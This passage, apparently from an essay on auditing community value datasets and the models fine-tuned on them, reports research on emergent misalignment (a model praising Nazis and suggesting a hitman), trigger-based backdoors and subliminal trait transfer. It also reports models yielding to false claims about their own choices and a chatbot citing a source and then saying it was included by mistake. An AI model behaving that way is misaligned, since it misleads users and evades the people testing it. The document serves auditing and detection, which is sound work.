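An annotator's choices alone can also support the wrong principle. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers politely ask for clarification, and an annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator explains in writing that the shorter answer sounded snarky and dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice could easily infer a taste for detail.

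Grounded Constitutional AI starts from the reasons people give for their choices. It adds principles drawn from people's general statements about how AI should behave, because choices between two harmless answers seldom reveal a rule against harmful advice. Of 51 people who compared the resulting constitution with one from an older method, 41 preferred the new one for themselves. But the new constitution also drew on a second dataset full of statements about ethics and safety, which the older method never received, so the comparison can't show how much the written reasons contributed.

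When another 50 people judged the principles one at a time, however, they showed no significant preference for either constitution's principles. This is another reason for the endorsement test to ask some members about complete policies as well as separate answers.

Bell and colleagues say their constitutions are only candidates. They warn against treating the method's scores as support from the people concerned, who have never seen the principles, and say those people should discuss and ratify the result. If the cooperative's drafters recorded their reasons as they worked, the auditor would have to guess much less.

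### What the data could have shown

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those people expressed in it. The answers people had to choose between determine which preferences the dataset can measure.

The method converts both answers in a pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks the difference down into a few recurring features. With the usual settings, it learns 32 features for a dataset, and about four apply to any one pair. A language model gives each feature a plain description, such as "uses emojis". These features are the measurable preferences. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being chosen, after adjusting for length. These estimates are the expressed preferences.

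Across seven public datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. When annotators had explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI did. One was that users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, strongly tended to vote against refusals, even when the other answer was toxic. The method can identify the individual pairs behind such a pattern, so a committee would know which examples to reread.

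An auditor still has to interpret the results carefully. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

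### Comparing the result with the claimed constitution

The auditor compares the inferred principles with the house rules. If a house rule has no counterpart among the inferred principles, the committee may have ignored it, or no pair may have tested it. The measurable preferences help the auditor tell which. The committee needs to explain any inferred principle that has no counterpart in the house rules. "Prefer the longer letter" is probably harmless, but "prefer the reply that ends the visit" would be a rule that nobody adopted.

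The auditor can also test the claimed rules directly. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, provide free software that takes a list of traits from the user and measures how strongly each one predicts people's choices. The main measure is

strength = κ × relevance

where κ (Cohen's kappa) is the agreement between the trait and the choices beyond what chance would produce, and relevance is the share of pairs to which the trait applies. A strength of 1 means that the trait applies everywhere and always wins.

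Like the 10% cut-off, this measure can hide a rule that applies to few examples. If the committee followed the mourning rule in all 30 examples, κ would be 1 and relevance 0.03, so strength would be only 0.03. In general chatbot data, that is about as strong as people's mild dislike of answers that end with a follow-up question. The auditor should report κ and relevance separately.

Even a perfect match between two lists of principles would leave room for doubt, because the same list can be applied in different ways. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied fixed sets of principles using two methods. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked the better answer in each pair. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on only 73% of the pairs, compared with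 the 50% expected by chance. Rewriting the vaguest principles raised agreement to 78%.

Changing the model also changed the results. When two different models both rated a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model judged twice. Clifford and colleagues also found that quite different constitutions could explain the same data equally well. An auditor who reports that "the examples follow the house rules" should therefore name the model that applied the rules, explain how it combined them, and repeat the test with a second model.

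The most informative test is probably to compare the claimed rules with two controls. The auditor has a language model pick the committee's answer from each pair, first with the cooperative's rules, then with the neighbouring cooperative's rules, and then with no rules. If it succeeds 84%, 70% and 68% of the time, the cooperative's rules explain a good deal of the committee's choices. If the figures are 84%, 83% and 82%, the rules explain almost nothing, because the committee has mostly chosen answers that any model would favour without them. That may be fine for repairs, but it would be a warning for mourning visits, where the custom of the sixty differs from a model's likely default.

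### Certificates that update: SIEVE

An audit gives a result for one date. The *SIEVE* proposal for code datasets would replace this one-time result with a certificate that changes as people check more of the data. A sponsor submits a dataset, names the properties to check, such as whether each program builds, and sets the highest acceptable failure rate. Volunteer validators check the items in an order set by a public random number. Separate arbiters rerun the checks and update the certificate, which anyone can challenge.

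The statistics have to allow for constant looking. The figure of 59 holds only if the auditor fixes it in advance. Someone who checks the running total after every example and stops as soon as it looks good will certify bad datasets too often. The proposal avoids this with a confidence sequence, a series of ranges for the true failure rate which, with 95% probability, are all correct at once, however often anyone looks. After t checks with an observed failure rate p̂, the upper limit is the smallest u above p̂ for which

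t × d(p̂, u) ≥ ln(2 log₂(2t) / δ)

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two failure rates are, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The dataset is "clean" when the upper limit is at or below the acceptable rate, "dirty" when the lower limit is at or above that rate, and "pending" otherwise.

An auditor who wants to be able to look at the results at any time needs to check more examples. If none fail, it takes 112 to show that fewer than 5% are faulty, nearly twice the usual 59. The paper's own illustration seems to understate how much extra checking is needed. Its sample certificate lists seven failures in 2,500 checks and an upper limit of 0.48% on the failure rate, just inside the acceptable rate of 0.5%. The formula gives an upper limit of about 0.83%, so that dataset should still be pending. The paper reports no trials yet.

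For code, the check is a program that gives the same result every time. For values, members' judgment has to take its place, which would change several parts of the scheme:

- **What a failure is.** A program either builds or doesn't, but an answer about guests may please 70% of members. One solution is for each check to pair a random member with a random example and record a yes or a no. The certificate then estimates the average rejection rate, and the general meeting has to decide how much rejection is acceptable.
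- **Who may check.** Any competent user can test whether code builds. Only members can say whether an answer fits their norms, and the random number has to select the member as well as the example.
- **What an arbiter can repeat.** Rerunning a program settles a dispute, but asking a member again may produce a different answer. The arbiter can confirm only that the right person answered the right question.
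- **What becomes public.** The proposal publishes the evidence for every check. For members' judgments, that would end the secret ballot, so the individual answers would have to stay private.
- **How long old checks count.** The formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same. After the meeting changes the guest rule, or enough members move out, the count should start again.

The sixty would also need a separate certificate for the mourning examples. The scheme works rather well for these because it can detect a bad failure quickly. Suppose the cooperative accepts a rejection rate of up to 20%, and eight of the first ten members asked reject the example they see. The lower limit on the rejection rate is then already about 31%, so the certificate reads "dirty" after ten short conversations. Showing that the examples are acceptable would take longer, since it requires at least 25 approvals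 in a row.

### Would members approve anything?

All of this relies on members noticing when an answer is wrong, and there is some evidence that people don't. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 crowd workers to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain the choice. In 200 cases the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. The workers failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One worker rejected a wrong answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised it as "specific and accurate" after the swap.

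If members behave like these workers, a committee could collect approval for almost anything. But the workers were judging unfamiliar text on subjects in which they had no stake, and a member of the sixty reading about her own family's mourning should do better than a stranger reading about Lucifer. In an earlier experiment that Wu cites, which reversed people's stated moral views, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes, which is still worrying. The experiment with the workers also measured whether they remembered a choice, not whether they would approve a bad answer on first reading. And 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps, so some may have noticed and said nothing.

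The reversed answers let the auditor estimate how serious the problem is. Suppose some members approve everything, while the rest read carefully and reject every reversed answer. The approval rate for reversed answers, s, is then the share of members who approve everything. If a is the approval rate for the committee's answers, the rate among careful readers is

(a − s) / (1 − s)

Suppose some members read carefully and reject every reversed answer, while the rest approve everything. If members overall approve 93% of the committee's answers and 30% of the reversed ones, the careful readers approve 90% of the committee's answers, and the dataset still passes. If members overall approve 80% of the reversed answers, the careful readers approve only 65% of the committee's answers, and the dataset fails. Real members won't divide so neatly into two groups, but the calculation shows why a 93% approval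 rate has to be read alongside the approval rate for reversed answers.

A better design also makes it harder for members to agree without thinking. The auditor can ask members what the assistant should say before showing them any answer, or have them choose between the committee's answer and a control without knowing which is which. No page should include the words "your cooperative decided this".

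Using AI judges instead would not solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always disputed this when their earlier reasoning was still visible. But one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 52% of the time when the earlier turn contained only its choice, up from 1.5%. Most of the models changed their answers when openly pressured to do so.

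A tendency to say yes raises approval rates, so it can make a bad dataset pass but can't make a good one fail. If the 40 members of the sixty tend to agree with whatever they see and still approve only 20% of the mourning examples, their real approval rate is probably even lower.

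## Does certifying the dataset certify the model trained on it?

Even if the cooperative's 1,000 examples pass every audit, the assistant its members use may still give answers that few of them would endorse. Those answers also depend on the base model, the training method and sometimes the model that drafted the examples.

### Questions the dataset does not cover

The mourning examples explain what to do after a death in the family, but they may not cover a member who wants to hold a vigil for a neighbour. One hypothesis in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers) is that a model falls back on its earlier training when the new data leave a question open. The 21 models in Meta's study leaned secular, so that fallback is not neutral.

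Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how much fine-tuning on some questions changes a model's answers to others. They took US survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They held some questions out of training, reworded each of the rest in 25 ways, and built 11 training sets across which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100%. On the questions used in training, the models gave the more common answer even more often than it appeared in the data. On the held-out questions, their answers shifted in the same direction but less, and making the data more lopsided than 70–30 made little further difference.

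Both results are bad news for the sixty. If 21 of the 30 mourning examples follow the majority's idea of a considerate visit and nine follow the sixty's, the assistant may give the majority's answer well over 70% of the time. Its answers about the vigil may still reflect much of the base model's view.

The training method matters too. Liu and colleagues gave copies of a model various partisan leanings. Further fine-tuning on balanced example answers removed those leanings, but direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference data, left them nearly unchanged even when the data were equally balanced. An auditor who saw only the balanced data could not have predicted whether the resulting model would still be partisan.

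Data that nobody meant as a value dataset can also change a model's positions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model separately on WildChat and Alpaca, two popular collections of general instructions and conversations. Training on WildChat made neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more likely. Training on Alpaca barely changed how likely neutral answers were, but made supportive ones 15 points more likely. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made the model more neutral because its replies came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

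### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported this effect, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extended the work in *Nature*. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning about it.

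The model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, up from 0% before training, on eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It praised Nazi ideology and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

Models trained on secure code did not change this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the examples' implied intent matters as well as their content. The comparison supports this well, since the insecure code was the same whether or not the user had asked for it.

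Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and dangerous sports recommendations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect holds across model families, sizes and training methods, including the smallest possible LoRA add-on, but researchers still dispute its cause.

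Two findings suggest that the result of fine-tuning depends on the base model as well as the dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterward. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a few directions in a model's internal activity throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left them at 27.5%. The narrow training seems to strengthen a persona that the base model could already produce.

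A few bad examples in the cooperative's file would probably not do this. Betley and colleagues cite a later experiment in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. They also caution that their test questions may not predict harm in practice, and most of the datasets were at least partly synthetic. A file whose examples share one bad purpose is a greater concern for the cooperative. If the board had the committee write hundreds of answers that subtly misinform members about their right to appeal, each could pass for an honest mistake, and the model trained on them might also give harmful answers on other subjects.

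### Subliminal learning

In an experiment that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, a dataset passed on a trait that a careful reader could not have found in it, unlike the flaws in insecure code. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. Software discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining replies. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

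In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with cats and 25,800 number sequences. The student named the cat 87% of the time when they trained the smallest possible LoRA add-on, but only 3% of the time when they trained every parameter.

Studies disagree about how the size of the add-on affects transfer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect peaked at medium sizes and vanished with full fine-tuning, and called it fragile. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, separately for each size, the peak disappeared and transfer grew stronger as the add-on shrank. More data also strengthened transfer, and full fine-tuning needed far more data to show it. The stronger transfer with small add-ons is a concern for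 small groups, because those are the add-ons they can afford. However, the main experiments in both studies used at least 10,000 examples, at least ten times as many as the cooperative has.

Nief and colleagues were right that context matters. One student model was trained under a standing instruction that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves, its teacher's favourite animal, in 98% of answers under that instruction, 13% with no instruction and 1% under an instruction that called it Qwen. An auditor who tested it only under the Qwen instruction would have missed the trait.

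The trait also passes much more easily between copies of one model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and read their training data in a different order, 19% of students did so, typically by less than one percentage point.

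Some traits don't transfer at all. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) extends the effect to eight other kinds of task. Summaries transferred a preference for whales almost every time, but never a preference for giraffes.

Liu and colleagues found the same with political and religious leanings as with animals. They trained students on a biased teacher's answers to ordinary tasks, with no opinion questions, and the students took on its leanings. Prose can carry faint clues that numbers can't, so some of this influence may be visible. Feng and colleagues describe a related experiment in which people and AI judges could often spot traces of the teacher's preference in text that had passed a strict filter.

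A language model drafted 580 of the cooperative's examples. If it was the plain base model, it had no special trait to pass to the copy being fine-tuned. It could pass one on if someone had instructed it to discourage late visitors, or if it had already been trained on another group's norms. Reading all 580 answers might not reveal either, so the log should record the drafting model's exact version and every instruction it received.

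Deleting suspect examples may not help. Google DeepMind's researchers fine-tuned an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The student picked up its teacher's habit of doubting that the year was 2026. The researchers dropped the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, but this had almost no effect. When they kept those prompts but used answers written by other models, the habit disappeared. They doubt this was subliminal learning, because teacher and student had different starting weights. These were informal experiments on a few traits, but they suggest that if an auditor finds a slant in the model-written answers about visitors, members should rewrite those answers instead of just removing them.

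### How well models follow a community's norms

Even without hidden traits, a model may be bad at recognising what a group values. *VASTU*, which found that small fine-tuned models beat every prompted one, used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. Models had to tell comments in the top 5% by score from those in the bottom 70%. The main measure is roughly the chance that a model ranks a random comment from the top 5% above a random one from the bottom 70%, so guessing scores 0.5.

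| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted with a description of the community and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned, with the comment alone | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned, with the same context as GPT-4o | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier, trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained on each community separately | 0.74 |

With simple prompts, the chat models missed more than 80% of the valued comments. They gave low ratings to swearing, short jokes and references that only regulars would understand. Fine-tuning clearly helps, but the last two rows give groups reason to be cautious in their claims. Training on a community's own comments added only 0.01 to the best score, so most of what that classifier learned was common to all 15 communities. Part of the classifier's lead may also come from the scoring, since it gave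 probabilities while the chat models answered only high or low.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities. In one task, a model received a profile of the community, a post and about four replies, and had to pick the reply that members preferred. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 39%, although it could identify a community from its voting pattern 84% of the time. Results were worse for small communities, which are the most likely to want their own model. Neither study tested models newer than 2025, so current ones may do better.

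Both studies treat upvotes as the right answer. As on the relationship forum, an upvote shows that a voter liked a comment, not that members want an assistant to say the same in their name. A comment's score also depends on when it appeared, where it stood on the page and whether others had already upvoted it. Reddit publishes only upvotes minus downvotes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the real counts. A comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes has the same score as one with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes, though the second split its voters almost evenly.

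### What the certificate should name

A certificate for the finished assistant has to specify everything that could change its behaviour. The cooperative's might look like this:

| The certificate names | The cooperative's entry | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | The file's fingerprint, plus the model that drafted 580 answers and its instructions | Adding, removing or editing an example |
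| Base model | The exact version of an open-weight model | A new base model, or merging the assistant with another model |
| Training recipe | Method, size of the add-on, learning rate, number of passes and the assistant's standing instructions | A change to any of these |
| Behaviour tests | 200 questions written by members, with results for the sixty and the other 540 | Failing a later retest |
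| Use | Explaining house rules and drafting first replies to complaints | A new use, such as deciding who pays a fine |
| Rules | The house rules in force on the test date | An amendment to the guest, noise or repair rules |

The certificate also needs an expiry date, no later than the end of the committee's mandate, because the group's membership changes even when the model doesn't.

The committee doesn't always have to start again when a certificate becomes void. If the widow withdraws her letter, the committee can retrain on the remaining 999 examples and rerun the 200 questions. If the base model changes, it has to run the same tests, but the evidence about the dataset still holds. If the guest rule changes, it has to revise the affected examples and put them to members again. Merging is the hardest case. If the cooperative combines its add-on with one from a neighbouring house, the result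 may follow rules that neither house adopted. Perry and colleagues list how to trace whose work a merged model rests on as an open problem.

### Tests written by the group

Members should write the test questions without seeing the training examples, and the sixty should write some of the questions about mourning. The drafters shouldn't see any of the questions until testing is over. Some questions should cover situations missing from the dataset, such as the vigil. Others should have nothing to do with housing, because emergent misalignment would show up in the model's answers to those.

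Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers more often when a question resembled the training data in form. Some tests should therefore look like the training examples, and all should use the standing instructions the assistant will have once deployed.

As in the endorsement test, the auditor should use the base model's answers as a comparison. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds a second comparison by pairing each harmful fine-tune with a similar but harmless one. The cooperative could likewise train a second copy of the model on 1,000 bland answers from the house office. If both copies become ruder, the cause is probably the training process rather than the committee's norms.

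A short test can catch a strong effect. If a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, 20 questions have a 99% chance of producing at least one. At a rate of 1%, the chance falls to 18%. Deliberately hidden misbehavior is harder to find. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Members could ask such a model thousands of questions without typing the trigger.

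### Certifying the data or the model

The best reason to certify the dataset is that members can read it. They can object to a specific example, trace it to its drafter and vote on a correction. The evidence of mandate and consent also concerns the dataset, and questioning the assistant would not reveal whether a meeting had authorized that dataset. A dataset certificate also stays valid when the base model goes out of date, which may happen every few months.

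The case for certifying the fine-tuned model is that its answers affect people directly. Only tests of that model can detect the effects of the base model, the training recipe or hidden traits passed on by a model that drafted the data. Sometimes there is no dataset to certify, as with Community Models, where the model uses a constitution each time it answers. But a test covers only the questions its designers thought to include, and its result doesn't apply to the model's next version.

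The cooperative needs both, and can spread the cost by auditing the dataset once and running the 200 questions before each release. If it can afford only one, testing the assistant's answers matters more before members rely on it, but if the cooperative is only passing its examples to other houses, it should certify the data. A neighbour that trains a different base model on those examples can rely on the evidence of whose norms they express, but it has to test its own assistant from scratch.

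## Who could act as the certifier, and who checks them?

Whoever certifies the cooperative's 1,000 examples, the finished assistant or both must know the members' norms well enough to recognise a bad answer about a mourning visit. The certifier must also be able to fail the committee without suffering for it, and few people or bodies meet both conditions.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the norms | Independence | Cost | Power to revoke |
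|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group itself | Best, if it asks the sixty separately | None, though a panel can be independent of the committee | Members' time | Can end the mandate and withdraw its approval |
| Its religious or professional office | Good on doctrine or professional rules, weaker on daily practice | Depends on who appoints the office-holder | Usually low | Can withdraw its approval, which matters if members respect the office |
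| The vendor's advisory board | Depends on who sits on it | Poor, because the vendor picks the members | The vendor pays | Usually none beyond resigning |
| The hosting platform | Almost none | Has no stake in the norms, but wants more uploads | Low per dataset | Can remove a file or a label, but not copies already downloaded |
| An independent auditor | Has to learn from members | Good, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Highest | Can withdraw the certificate |
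| The state | Uneven, and often poor for minorities | Free of the vendor, but not of politics | Falls on taxpayers or applicants | Strongest, since it can add legal penalties |

The cooperative could divide the job. The sixty would judge the mourning examples, and an outside auditor would draw the sample, count the answers and sign the result. The auditor then needs to know very little about mourning, and the sixty don't have to be neutral. This works only if the auditor chooses which of the sixty to ask, because a committee would pick the agreeable ones.

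### NurAI and its supervisory board

The closest real case is in Malaysia, where Ahmad Fakhruddin Fakhrurazi, an MP and religious teacher, warned parliament in February 2025 that AI could become an "unauthorised" teacher of Islamic faith and law. The Star's *PAS MP warns AI could threaten Islamic understanding, urges Jakim to act* (2025) reports that he asked what JAKIM, the federal department for Islamic affairs, planned to do about it.

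Six months later Zetrix AI, a Malaysian technology company, launched NurAI, a chatbot it describes as the first language model aligned with Shariah, or Islamic law. The deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, opened the launch and described NurAI as developed entirely on Islamic values, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Launches NurAI, World's First Shariah-Compliant LLM Application* (2025). But Bandial's *Malaysia’s Zetrix AI launches first Shariah-aligned large language model* notes that Zetrix built it on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with technical help from Chinese researchers. Most small developers reasonably start from someone else's model, but a certifier would then have to test the answers NurAI gives on questions its Islamic training doesn't cover.

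Malay Mail (2025) published a hands-on test of the chatbot NurAI in the week it launched. In an answer about halal certification for a restaurant, NurAI cited fatwas (Islamic legal opinions) from Penang and Johor. When the testers asked for more detail about the sources, it replied that it had included the reference by mistake. This was one exchange with a beta version, so it doesn't show how often NurAI makes such errors now. A certifier would have to catch errors like this, because a user who hadn't asked the second question would have been left with an official-sounding source.

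Zetrix planned to charge up to 200 ringgit a month for its top subscription, which offers "Advanced Islamic and Shariah Guidance", and it advised users to consult qualified scholars for formal rulings. That advice is sensible, but it means the company sells religious guidance without taking responsibility for the rulings.

Zetrix AI writes in *Malaysia Builds the World’s First Shariah-Aligned AI* that a "formal Shariah Supervisory Board" guides NurAI. The page does not name the board's members or explain who appointed them or what happens if they object to an answer. Labuan FSA, a Malaysian financial regulator, also has a Shariah council. *Shariah Supervisory Council*, published by Labuan FSA, lists the current members and their term, from August 2026 to July 2028. The regulator appoints them, so the businesses whose products they review cannot choose them. Zetrix could easily publish its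 members' names and terms, but the board would still belong to the company that sells NurAI.

The company has also described its religious backing in two ways. On the page about the board, the company says it is collaborating with JAKIM, Indonesia's council of Islamic scholars, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy and Al-Azhar University in Egypt to help shape frameworks "in the future". Zetrix AI's *ZETRIX 2025 Update* says the company developed NurAI "under the guidance of" scholars including those four bodies. Both statements could be true if some of their scholars gave informal advice. But a reader of the second would think the four institutions had overseen the work, and a certifier should ask them to confirm that.

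### The letter of intent, and what followed

On 9 September 2025 Malaysia's minister for religious affairs, Mohd Na'im Mokhtar, urged the country's Islamic authorities to write Shariah guidelines for AI (Kamel, 2025, *Religious Authorities Urged To Develop Shariah Guidelines For AI Use*). Four days later Zetrix signed a letter of intent with the government. A Zetrix director handed the letter to JAKIM's director general, Sirajuddin Suhaimee, in the presence of the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim.

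Zetrix AI (2025) announced that it and JAKIM "propose to collaborate" on developing certification standards for AI based on Islamic principles, promoting Malaysia as a world centre for Islamic AI, and creating an official JAKIM channel on NurAI for fatwas and halal information. JAKIM "would play a central role" in guiding NurAI's certification. The Star's *Jakim collaborating with Zetrix AI to create world's first Shariah-compliant AI framework* (2025) states that JAKIM "will" play this role. The article quotes the Zetrix director and reports the prime minister's remarks, but has no statement from JAKIM.

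The three areas are hard to combine. If JAKIM promoted the industry and published its own material through NurAI, it would have an interest in the product's success. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a third party as having no interest in using the object it certifies, so JAKIM would have trouble qualifying as one. It could avoid the conflict by giving the certification to a separate office, or by opening its channel to competing products on the same terms.

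Most public information about the work since then also comes from Zetrix. In its 2025 annual report, Zetrix AI says it collaborated with JAKIM "to support the development of" a framework, including guidance and oversight for NurAI. In March 2026 it announced Islamic finance tools based on NurAI, developed with INCEIF University. According to The Star's *Zetrix AI, INCEIF University develop Islamic finance AI agents built on NurAI* (2026), the company and the university were still working towards a joint oversight committee, and mentioned "ongoing engagement" with JAKIM.

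JAKIM's public statements about AI in 2026 have been about using AI in the halal industry, not about certifying AI systems. In January Sirajuddin spoke about a planned technology centre for the industry (Bernama, *JAKIM To Harness AI, Robotics To Strengthen Halal Industry*, 2026). In May he described a system that will use AI to process halal applications faster (Bernama, *JAKIM To Use AI To Speed Up Halal Certification Process*, 2026).

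On 1 December 2026 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, one of the four bodies Zetrix names, opened a four-day session in Putrajaya, organised with JAKIM. Anwar asked the scholars for new fatwas and firm recommendations on technology, and said that politicians alone should not decide such matters. Astro Awani's report on the speech, *Penerapan AI perlu berlandas aspek kemanusiaan, nilai dan etika* (2026), mentions no AI standard. Almost 15 months after the letter, no certificate for NurAI and no finished standard had become public, so for now NurAI's claim to be Shariah-aligned is a self-declaration. JAKIM may be drafting a standard in private, and a first standard of this kind could well take years.

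### What a JAKIM certificate could establish

A certificate from JAKIM would be valuable, but it would not settle what Islamic law requires. Ab Razak (2026), in *Exploring AI-driven fatwa automation for Hajj and ʿumrah*, explains that Malaysia's states hold the power to issue fatwas. A fatwa from a state's mufti and fatwa committee becomes binding only when the state's ruler consents and the government publishes it in the official gazette. A national council, for which JAKIM is the secretariat, also passes resolutions, but these are advisory unless a state adopts them.

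JAKIM could therefore certify fidelity, meaning that NurAI correctly reproduces a gazetted Johor fatwa. It could not make NurAI's own answer binding in Johor, and the correct answer might be different in Penang. Ab Razak et al. (2026) list such jurisdictional confusion among the risks of using AI for religious rulings. Zetrix also offers NurAI to Muslims worldwide, and those outside Malaysia have never authorized JAKIM to speak for them.

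Ab Razak proposes a narrower system for pilgrims instead. It would draw only on authenticated Malaysian rulings, run on official websites under the supervision of accredited scholars, keep an audit trail, and pass hard questions to a human mufti. Nobody has built it, but it would be much easier to certify than a general chatbot, because an auditor could compare each answer with the ruling behind it.

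The state's power is also a reason for caution. In February 2026, JAKIM was stepping up work with Malaysia's communications regulator to monitor and block "deviant" religious teaching online (The Sun Daily, *Jakim and MCMC intensify online crackdown on deviant teachings*, 2026). A Muslim minority whose teaching JAKIM rejects could hardly expect a fair hearing if it applied for a certificate. Applying could even be dangerous, because it would reveal to the authorities who the group was and what it taught.

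### Accreditation, rivals and fees

JAKIM's long experience with food shows how one certifier can check another. An abattoir abroad gets its halal certificate from a local certifier. A Malaysian shopper has no way to judge that certifier, so JAKIM examines it and decides whether to recognise its certificates. This check on the certifier's competence and independence is called accreditation. Zetrix AI (2025) says in its announcement for the foreign press that JAKIM accredits certifiers in nearly 50 countries.

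Halal certifiers can disagree in good faith. Some accept stunning an animal before slaughter and others don't, so a shopper who cares has to know whose mark is on the packet. Rival certifiers could also be useful for value datasets. One might certify that the cooperative's general meeting adopted the examples, while another, chosen by the sixty, might certify that the mourning examples describe their customs correctly. But a committee rejected by one certifier may look for a more lenient one. Certifiers can limit this by publishing refusals as well as certificates, and by asking every applicant about earlier attempts.

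The business that wants a certificate generally pays for it, which gives the certifier a reason to keep its client happy. The cooperative can weaken that incentive by paying the whole fee before the audit starts and by letting a panel from outside the committee choose the auditor. It should not promise the auditor next year's work.

Certifying a value dataset differs from certifying food in two ways. A food inspector can trace gelatine to a pig regardless of what shoppers believe, but an inspector can only find out what counts as considerate in the building by asking the people who live there. Halal certifiers also start from a written standard, while the cooperative has to write its own requirement first, including how much rejection by the sixty it will accept.

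For a small group, checking the auditor can be quite simple. Suppose the auditor reports tracing 59 examples to their sources but invented 15 of the results. If a second person repeats ten of the 59 checks, chosen at random, there is a 96% chance that the ten will include at least one invented result. Ten checks take under two hours. The second person could come from a neighbouring cooperative, because repeating a check takes less skill than designing the audit. The chain of checks has to stop somewhere, and in the cooperative it should stop at the general meeting, with the evidence open to any member who doubts the result.

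### What existing certificates and laws leave out

Ordinary certification has standards for certifiers, including ISO/IEC 17065 and, for AI, ISO/IEC 42006. These standards address incompetent or compromised certifiers, but even an honest certifier can certify something other than a group's authority.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning how an organisation governs its AI work. In June 2026 Cedars Digital (2026), a Singapore company that sells carbon-accounting software, announced that it had obtained a certificate, which SGS issued. A separate firm, Deloitte, had advised the company. Keeping the two roles apart is good practice, since an adviser who also certified would be judging its own advice. But the certificate covers how the company governs its AI, and a company could do that carefully while training a model on norms that no group had authorised.

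Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies developers who license their training data, comes closest to certifying origin. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme covers the ethics of AI systems. A certificate of authority might make four claims, and mandate is the only one that none of these schemes covers. A landlord could hold all of these certificates for an assistant presented as representing tenants who have never heard of it.

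Public law does not solve this problem. The EU requires a model's provider to summarize its training data, but a group that fine-tunes with less than a set amount of computing power does not count as a provider. The cooperative's training run cost under $50 and is almost certainly below that threshold. California's AB 2013, which also requires disclosure of training data, does cover fine-tuning. Such disclosure helps an outsider learn where examples came from, but it would not reveal that 31 people at a nearly empty meeting had approved them, or that no meeting took place.

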